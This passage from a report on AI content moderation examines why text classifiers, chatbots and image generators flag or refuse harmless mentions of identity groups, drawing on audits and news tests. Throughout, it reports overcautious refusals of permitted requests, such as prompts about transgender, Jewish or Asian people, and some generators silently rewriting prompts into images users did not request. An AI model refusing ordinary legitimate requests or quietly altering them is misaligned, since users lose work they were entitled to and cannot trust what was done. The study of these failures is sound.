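Google's result has a simpler explanation. Its service scores every text for "religion and belief", a category that describes the text's topic and doesn't imply harm. The audit uses each text's highest score in any category, so a harmless plot about Buddhists gets a high score because the service correctly identifies its subject.

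### The reasons behind the flags

When the audited services wrongly flagged text, they tended to flag text about disability for self-harm, text about non-Christian religions for hate, and text about both LGBT and straight people for sexual content.

The sexual-content flags are consistent with a learned association with pornography, because "gay" and "lesbian" are common labels on pornographic sites. The result for straight people fits this explanation less well, since these sites rarely need to label a scene as heterosexual. Straight and gay identities both concern whom people are attracted to, so a filter may react to the subject of sexuality even if it learned nothing from pornographic labels.

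A film counted as straight if Wikipedia listed it as an American romantic comedy and not as LGBT-related. Many romantic comedies have plots about sex, so a filter may be reacting to those plots rather than to anyone's identity.

The researchers read 100 wrongly flagged texts for each service, 50 short and 50 longer, to see what they were about. Of OpenAI's longer texts, 25 had sexual content and 29 had violence. One summarized an episode in which a girl accuses her stepfather of rape. Of the short texts, 42 were about politics and 3 had sexual content. Most of these errors therefore involve difficult subjects, and few show how the service handles everyday scenes, such as a couple cooking dinner.

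The self-harm flags could also reflect the subject matter of the audited texts rather than bias. The audit's list of disability terms includes "depression" and "anxiety", and people who write about depression often mention self-harm. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that their film and television texts can't show that identity alone caused a flag.

### White and non-white texts

The written findings on why the services flagged texts don't mention race, so they don't identify any racial group whose texts were flagged as sexual. The appendix's charts of reasons and the overall ratios divide race only into "white" and "non-white".

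| Service | Short, white | Short, non-white | Longer, white | Longer, non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | 2.04 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.95 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Claude (flags) | 1.97 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.53 |

All three services over-flagged both groups' short texts, and the ratio was higher for white people each time. Many comments that mention white people are arguments about race, and one of the paper's examples is about white Europeans being blamed for the world's problems. If pornographic labels explained the over-flagging, the ratio should be lower for white people, because pornographic sites seldom mention whiteness.

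OpenAI's service reversed the order on longer texts, wrongly flagging about 9% of those about non-white people and 5% of those about white people. However, the white group had only 326 longer texts, and its true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.98, so the difference may be due to chance.

Texts often mention several groups at once, so the researchers also ran a regression, which estimates each group's effect while holding the others constant. With OpenAI's service, mentioning non-white people raised the odds of a wrong flag by 38%, mentioning white people by 55% and mentioning women by 99%. Mentioning non-Christian religions tripled the odds. Because the regression treats race and gender as separate effects, it can't show whether "Asian woman", a combination that pornographic sites sell, is more likely to trigger a flag than the effects of "Asian" and "woman" would suggest.

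Merging the racial groups could hide a strong bias. In the example of 10,000 texts, the service flagged the 400 texts about Latina women at three times the average rate of 5%. If those texts were part of a non-white group of 4,000, and the service flagged the other 3,600 at the average rate, the rate for the whole group would be only 1.2 times the average.

The term lists cause further problems, though they were used to assign a racial group to only a small part of the texts. The researchers dropped "black" on its own because it often refers only to a colour, but kept phrases such as "black woman", as well as "Asian" and "Latina". The list of slurs for Asian people contained "pancake" and "brownie", so a recipe could count as a text about Asian people.

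The researchers checked the automatic tagging against comments that people had tagged by hand and found it 94% accurate for non-white groups. Only 5% of those comments mentioned non-white people, so a list that tagged nothing would have been more accurate, at 95%.

"Interracial" is not on any of the lists, and mixed couples were not a category, so the audit has no result for the term that most closely matches a pornographic label.

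### Phrases that differ by one word

The part of the audit that used Jigsaw's template phrases avoids most of these problems. The researchers sent the services 60,560 of these phrases, which average only five words. Combining the researchers' ratios with the error counts in the appendix gives approximate false positive rates, assuming half of each group's phrases are harmless.

| Group named in the phrase | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
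|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0% | 49% | 5% |
| White | 0% | 32% | 33% |
| LGBT | 1.0% | 25% | 4% |
| Straight | 0.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Women | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Men | 0% | 5% | 12% |

OpenAI's service flagged at most one of about 9,800 harmless phrases that name a non-white group. The number of phrases is consistent with 13 of Jigsaw's terms, including "Asian", "Black" and "Latina". The flag covers every category, including sexual content, so the service almost never treated these words as sexual in a short, neutral phrase.

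This is the audit's best evidence against the suspicion about pornographic labels, but it covers only one service and a very easy test. Proebsting and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained its model on similar templates, so the model may handle "I am a Latina person" correctly and still make mistakes with a description of a Latina woman getting dressed for work. The training also helped less with sexual orientation, which accounted for most of the service's few errors.

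Llama Guard did much worse, flagging about half of the harmless phrases naming non-white groups. A racial or national term was often enough to trigger a flag. A sexual association is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should have made "female" one of the most flagged terms, yet the model flagged only 4% of the phrases about women. Llama Guard's instructions put hateful statements about race in its first category, and the model may have learned to associate any mention of race in a short text with hate.

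Claude flagged a third of the phrases about white people and few of those about other racial groups. Pornography is unlikely to explain this either, because it rarely labels people as white. The model may have associated the word "white" with white supremacists, but nobody has tested that.

The table omits Jigsaw's Perspective because it returned only scores. Perspective's median score for harmless phrases about LGBT people was 3.6 times the overall median. The service did comparatively well on real comments, but it still gave unusually high scores to the kind of sentence that had exposed the problem years earlier.

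The researchers published their data and code, and both OpenAI's service and Llama Guard label flagged text with the category it violates. Someone could therefore sort the existing results by word and category to see whether Llama Guard flagged "Latina" as sexual more often than "European". Testing "interracial couple" would require new templates, with "married couple" as the baseline.

### Language models as moderators

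More recent tests have focused on language models, which can take a whole sentence into account. Some of them still make Jigsaw's old mistake. *Safety-Flag* (September 2026) compares six general language models and four specialised moderation models. In one of its test sentences, someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both flagged it as harmful, while Gemma 2 9B did not. This is only one example, and these are small models from 2023 and 2024, but it shows that a model can read the whole sentence and still misjudge it.

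A chatbot can also refuse a harmless message without any separate filter. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, the two highest rates for any group. The older Llama 3 8B refused to answer a message calling Judaism the speaker's heritage and identity because its response might seem discriminatory, which is a concern about prejudice rather than sex. Without a breakdown of the reasons for refusal, the figure for Latino people can't be counted as evidence of a sexual association.

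Fasching and Lelkes tested moderation systems on 1.3 million generated sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the targeted group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

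This behaviour looks like a blocklist from the outside, though both systems are learned models. It could equally be a deliberate policy, since a company may reasonably decide that a slur is unacceptable in any sentence. The same rule would make no sense for "Asian" or "gay", which people use to describe themselves. A useful follow-up would test slurs, neutral identity terms and the labels of pornographic sites in the same positive sentences, and record separately whether each system flagged them for hate or for sexual content.

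## Image generators that refuse or alter identity prompts

An image generator's prompt filter can make the same mistakes as a text moderation service, so it may reject a neutral identity description before the system draws anything. An output filter may also block the finished picture. Sometimes the generator returns a picture, but the people in it don't match the prompt.

### Refused prompts and black squares

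In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) put gender identity terms into ten templates, such as a person at a corporate event or people visiting a park in summer. They sent the resulting 231 prompts to DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E mini, and asked each model for four images per prompt.

When asked for a portrait of a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch, DALL·E 2 refused several prompts that described the person as "cisgender" (not transgender), "trans" or "transgender". It accepted the same sentence with just "man", "woman" or "person". Stable Diffusion returned black squares with a warning about NSFW content. The affected prompts included "A woman", a transgender man at a corporate event, and a drawing of a "latinx" (gender-neutral for Latino or Latina) person on a white background.

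DALL·E 2 showed an error message that the prompt might contain text its safety system did not allow, which suggests that it filtered prompts. Stable Diffusion could return three pictures and one black square for the same prompt. A filter that checked only the prompt would have blocked all four pictures or none, so this one must have checked the pictures, as Stable Diffusion's safety checker does.

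Four failures in a row would not have proved that the prompt itself was refused, because an output filter can also block every picture. If the filter blocks a quarter of the pictures from a prompt, all four fail only 0.4% of the time, but if it blocks 90% of them, all four fail 66% of the time. The wording of DALL·E 2's message is therefore better evidence of whether the prompt or the pictures were blocked than the number of refusals.

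DALL·E 2's prompt filter probably wasn't a simple blocklist, because it let through some prompts that combined "stroking" with an identity term. Ungless and colleagues suspect that the verb and the identity term together caused the refusals. A learned classifier could easily behave this way. In an invented example, the odds that a prompt is sexual start at 1 to 100, and "stroking" and "transgender" each multiply them by 15. Either word alone gives a probability of 13%, but together they give 69%, so a filter with a 50% threshold blocks only the combination.

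"Cisgender" is an unlikely label for a pornographic video, so its effect may come from the filter having learned to treat it like "transgender", which appears in similar sentences. Jigsaw's classifier seems to have learned to treat "bisexual" and "gay" alike for the same reason.

Stable Diffusion's filter was probably right to replace some images with black squares. Six annotators labelled 984 pictures from the three generators and found actual or implied nudity in 12% of the pictures for trans identities and 14% of those for "two-spirit", an Indigenous American identity. Both shares were significantly higher than for plain words such as "woman". "Transgender" was also the term that most often led to black squares, so at least part of the problem was that the generator produced sexualised images. It is impossible to tell whether the blocked drawing of a latinx person was sexual, and one blocked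 picture is weak evidence about the term, especially since "A woman" also produced a black square.

Ungless and colleagues also surveyed people who are not cisgender about possible remedies. Most rejected simple rules for limiting offensive content, and many asked for carefully chosen training data and a say in how the models are built.

### Audits of harmless requests

In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tried 161 prompts about people and subjects that attract stigma on Midjourney, DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing) and three models from Stability AI. About 24% of the 805 attempts met some form of moderation, ranging from a refused prompt to a blurred picture or fewer pictures than usual.

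The five generators moderated prompts about ethnicity and religion much less often. Only three of the 20 prompts were moderated by any generator: a person reading the Koran in public, a person from Gaza and a fundamentalist Muslim. That is between 3 and 15 of 100 attempts, depending on how many generators moderated each prompt. All five accepted prompts for a fundamentalist Christian, a fundamentalist Jew and people reading the Bible or the Torah. This suggests that the filters treat Muslims and Palestinians differently, but rules about hate or politics are a more likely reason than rules about sex. All five generators accepted a person wearing a hijab, although "hijab" is one of the tags that attract the most comments on XNXX.

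The generators also accepted prompts for an "lgbtq+ advocate" and a person undergoing gender transition. At least one rejected a "polyamorous" person, but none rejected people in an open relationship, so the word seems to have mattered more than the subject. This was clearest with "nude". All five generators refused every prompt containing the word or a derivative, even one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Yet some produced nudes when the prompt only named a famous painting. Riccio and colleagues concluded that the prompt filters probably relied on keywords.

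The audit included no prompts for an Asian, Black or Latina person or for an interracial couple, which are the main terms at issue here. The researchers also tried each prompt only once per generator, so they could have missed an occasional refusal.

A larger benchmark, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025), contains 4,600 harmless prompts that language models wrote to look risky. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested five systems on 1,800 of them. Two of its nine categories are relevant here.

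| System | Refused, "sexual content" | Refused, "discrimination" |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 13% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 62% | 34.5% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 28% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 34% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 0% |

These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. To be included, a prompt about sexual content needed one refusal in eight tries and a prompt about discrimination needed five, so the two columns aren't directly comparable either.

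The discrimination prompts name real groups but describe strange scenes. One asks for a Buddhist monk running into a brick wall, to show that Buddhists cannot walk through walls. A system might refuse this because it seems to mock Buddhists. FLUX1.1-Pro, which checks finished pictures, may have reacted to the collision, since it also refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence.

The benchmark's prompts about sexual content all mention or allude to sex. One, for example, describes a school nurse teaching students about safe sex. The results show that filters often confuse education with pornography, but they don't show whether adding "Latina" to the nurse's description would make a refusal more likely. The paper doesn't break down its results by identity term, but its prompts are public, so researchers could make that comparison.

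Cheng and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts to sound safer. For sexual content, this cut DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT from 36.5% to 7%, but only about two thirds of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. A company that rewrites prompts automatically can therefore lower its refusal rate by generating images the user didn't ask for.

Refusal rates depend strongly on which prompts are tested. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) tested prompts on subjects such as politics and immigration in different regions. Imagen 3 produced a picture for every prompt. DALL·E 3 refused mainly political prompts, and more often those about non-Western places. Auditors who ignored the subject of the prompts could mistake this pattern for a reaction to nationality itself.

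That study gave DALL·E 3 up to 25 attempts at each prompt and counted a refusal only if all of them failed, so its count can miss prompts that the system often refused. A prompt refused 80% of the time would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Meta's generator and mixed couples

On 3 April 2024, The Verge's *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman* reported dozens of attempts on Instagram to generate a picture of an Asian person with a white partner or friend. Only one succeeded, a request for an Asian woman with a Caucasian husband, and the same prompt failed on the next try. Replacing "white" with "Caucasian" did not help. A South Asian man with a Caucasian wife was also depicted correctly once, but the same prompt then produced two South Asian people.

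CNN repeated the test the next day and found the same problem with other combinations (Thorbecke, *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*). The table shows both news organisations' results.

| People in the prompt | People in the picture |
|---|---|
| Asian man, white wife | Two Asian people |
| Asian woman, Caucasian friend | Two Asian women |
| Asian woman, Black friend | Two Asian women |
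| Black woman, white husband | Two Black people |
| Black woman, Asian friend | Two Black women |
| Black Jewish man, Asian wife | As requested |

In every failure, both people had the race that the prompt mentioned first. Two prompts paired a Black woman with an Asian woman, and reversing the order reversed the result. This suggests that the generator applied the first racial term to everyone and that neither term was always dominant. Neither article reports a prompt that put the white person first, which would have been a good test. The pattern had exceptions. The Verge got more accurate pictures after changing "Black friend" to "African American friend", and CNN eventually got a white man with a Black woman after many attempts.

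Meta did not explain the failures. It referred CNN to a blog post from the previous September about its efforts to reduce bias.

A filter for sexual content is unlikely to have caused these failures. It should have reacted more to "wife" and "husband" than to "friend", but the friend prompts failed in the same way. The requests also produced pictures, whereas a filter would usually have blocked the requests.

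A better-fitting explanation is that generators often struggle to give two people or objects different attributes. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) examined this by making pictures from the intermediate layers of the text encoder, the part of a generator that turns a prompt into numbers. Of the prompts it tested, those with two objects of different colours failed most often. Sometimes the model gave an object the wrong colour because it was biased towards that colour. In other cases, such as "A green cat and a blue rocket", pictures from intermediate layers showed each object correctly, but the final picture failed to combine them.

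Meta's generator may have had both problems. Captions seldom state the race of both people in a photograph, so the generator probably saw few examples of how to assign two racial terms. It may also have learned that couples and friends usually look alike. A generator learns about mixed couples only from the pictures and captions in its training data, so it can miss how common they are in reality. In 2022, they made up about 19% of married opposite-sex couples in the United States, according to the census figures that Thorbecke cites.

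Filtering out pornography could have made the shortage worse, since pornographic titles are among the captions most likely to mention two races. This is speculative, and checking it would require Meta's training data.

A September 2026 study shows how strongly an image generator's defaults can override a request. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a neutral version of each scene, one that matched a stereotype and one that reversed it. For a scene of someone sprinting on a track, these might describe "a person", a Black person and a white person. The researchers made three pictures of each version with Qwen-Image, an open model. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of the requests for the stereotype but only 54% of the requests for its opposite. In 31% of the pictures for those opposite requests, it drew the stereotype.

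The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenes, ones where Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed stereotypes. Still, an Asian man with a white wife is a similar kind of request if a generator normally draws couples of one race. Asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, all four generators in the study drew a white couple. Two of them were OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, so recent systems still default to same-race couples.

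### The phrase "an interracial couple"

Meta's generator responded differently when CNN's Thorbecke asked simply for an interracial couple: "This image can’t be generated. Please try something else." Of the documented cases, this one best fits the suspicion that pornographic labels affect which prompts are flagged, because adult sites use "interracial" as a category.

The tool had attempted a picture of an Asian man with a white wife, so Meta can't have banned the subject altogether. The word "interracial" is a more likely trigger, either because it was on a blocklist or because a classifier had learned to associate it with pornography. An output filter could also have caused the refusal if the generator had produced a sexual picture. CNN does not report trying "a mixed-race couple" or "a married couple", which would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

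Meta may also have introduced the refusal in response to the bad publicity. On 4 April, the same day as CNN's test, The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reported that even "Asian man in suit" and "Asian woman smiling" produced an error message, as did "Latino man in suit" and "African American man in suit". A colleague of the reporter got the same result, so the problem was probably not limited to one user's account. Within about forty minutes, simple prompts such as "Asian man" worked again, but "Asian man and white woman" still produced two Asian people.

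If this was a deliberate block, it resembled Google's response to The Markup, which was to disable whole phrases in its advertising tool. It could equally have been a general fault, because the article doesn't say whether a prompt without a racial term, such as "man in suit", worked. The message asked the user to try again later, which fits a fault slightly better. Meta never explained what happened. The refusal CNN reported had different wording and came on a morning when other prompts with "Asian" were working, so the two events may be unrelated.

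A year later, OpenAI's video generator Sora accepted the phrase, but WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reported that interracial relationships were difficult to generate. According to Futurism's summary of the results, the prompt "an interracial couple" produced a Black couple in seven of ten videos. Specifying that one partner was Black and the other white worked half the time, and the remaining videos again showed Black couples.

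In all the videos with two Black people, one wore a white shirt and the other a black one. Sora had apparently applied the colour words to the clothes, another composition failure. If this also happened with the plain prompt, which contains no colour words, an automatic rewriting step may have added them.

Sora evidently linked "interracial" with Black people. The pornographic category also emphasizes Black people, but it usually pairs a Black man with a white woman, so pornography alone would not predict a Black couple. Ordinary writing about interracial marriage could have created the same link. The sample is also small, so seven results out of ten could reflect a true share anywhere from about a third to nine tenths.

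An expert quoted by Futurism used the phrase "indirect refusal" for a similar failure, in which Sora didn't follow a request for a fat person running. The phrase fits if moderation changes the request without showing the user, but it would be misleading if the model can't generate the scene.

The 2026 studies described here report no results for interracial prompts, although a test would be simple. A researcher could ask a current generator 100 times each for four pictures of people cooking dinner: an interracial couple, a mixed-race couple, a Black man with his white wife, and a married couple. If only "interracial" caused refusals, the word would be the likely trigger. If the generator also refused the mixed-race couple and the Black man with his white wife, it would be reacting to the subject. Any images it produced would show whether it had sexualised the couple or given both people the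 same race. If a phrase caused no refusals in 100 attempts, its true refusal rate would probably be below 3%.

### Refusals meant to avoid stereotypes

Some systems refuse identity prompts for a reason unrelated to sexual content. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, published in October, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two image models to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces. Each request was to make the person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, and either gay or straight, without adding people, flags or symbols. Each model received 8,016 requests, eight per face.

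OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on which collection the faces came from. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused only five. The OpenAI model refused requests for "gay" more often than for "straight", and for Asian and Hispanic identities more often than for Black or White ones.

Those counts alone don't show that the OpenAI model associates "gay", "Asian" and "Hispanic" with pornography. The reason given in the refusals quoted in the paper is that the edits could reinforce stereotypes or be discriminatory. One refusal is worded as an objection to "generating images based on stereotypes or making assumptions about someone’s identity". The objection is reasonable, because making a face look gay requires deciding what gay people look like.

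The pictures the models did produce support the objection. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time for these two models. When the models later wrote character sketches from the edited faces, they mentioned fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" versions. So although Gemini refused almost no requests, many of its pictures were stereotyped.

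A model's stated reason for a refusal does not prove what caused it. Concern about stereotypes doesn't obviously explain why the OpenAI model refused Asian and Hispanic edits more often than Black ones, and a learned association could have contributed. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every request named both a race and a sexual orientation. Asking for only "Asian", or for "Asian" with a neutral change such as a blue shirt, would show how much the racial term mattered.

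The OpenAI model also sometimes refused a request and then accepted it on another try. Datta and colleagues tried each request up to five times and counted it as refused only if no attempt produced a picture. For the collection with a 30% refusal rate, the average chance that a single attempt would fail could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The upper figure applies if every request had the same chance of failing on each attempt, because 0.79 to the fifth power is about 0.3.

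With Stable Diffusion, mixed results from one prompt suggested an output filter, because a fixed text filter would have produced the same result each time. That reasoning is weaker when a language model reads the request, since the model can respond differently to identical text. A tester now needs the refusal message or the system's own records to tell where the block occurred.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, Google's newer model, Nano Banana 2, returned no picture for 1,165 of 5,493 requests (21.2%), mostly in scenes about race, religion and profession. GPT Image 2 failed to return one only 18 times. The requests used neutral versions of the scenes, which leave out the attribute under test but can still name a group. A rule against stereotypes is a plausible cause, since the researchers built the scenes around known stereotypes, but the missing pictures alone do not establish it.

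In another experiment, Datta and colleagues asked for faces of people who looked as if they did or did not have a criminal record. With the original wording, the OpenAI model refused 79.3% of requests for a Black person with a criminal record and 17.3% of requests for a Black person without one. An audit that combined the two sets of requests would record a high refusal rate for "Black", even though most of those refusals blocked stereotyped images of a Black criminal.
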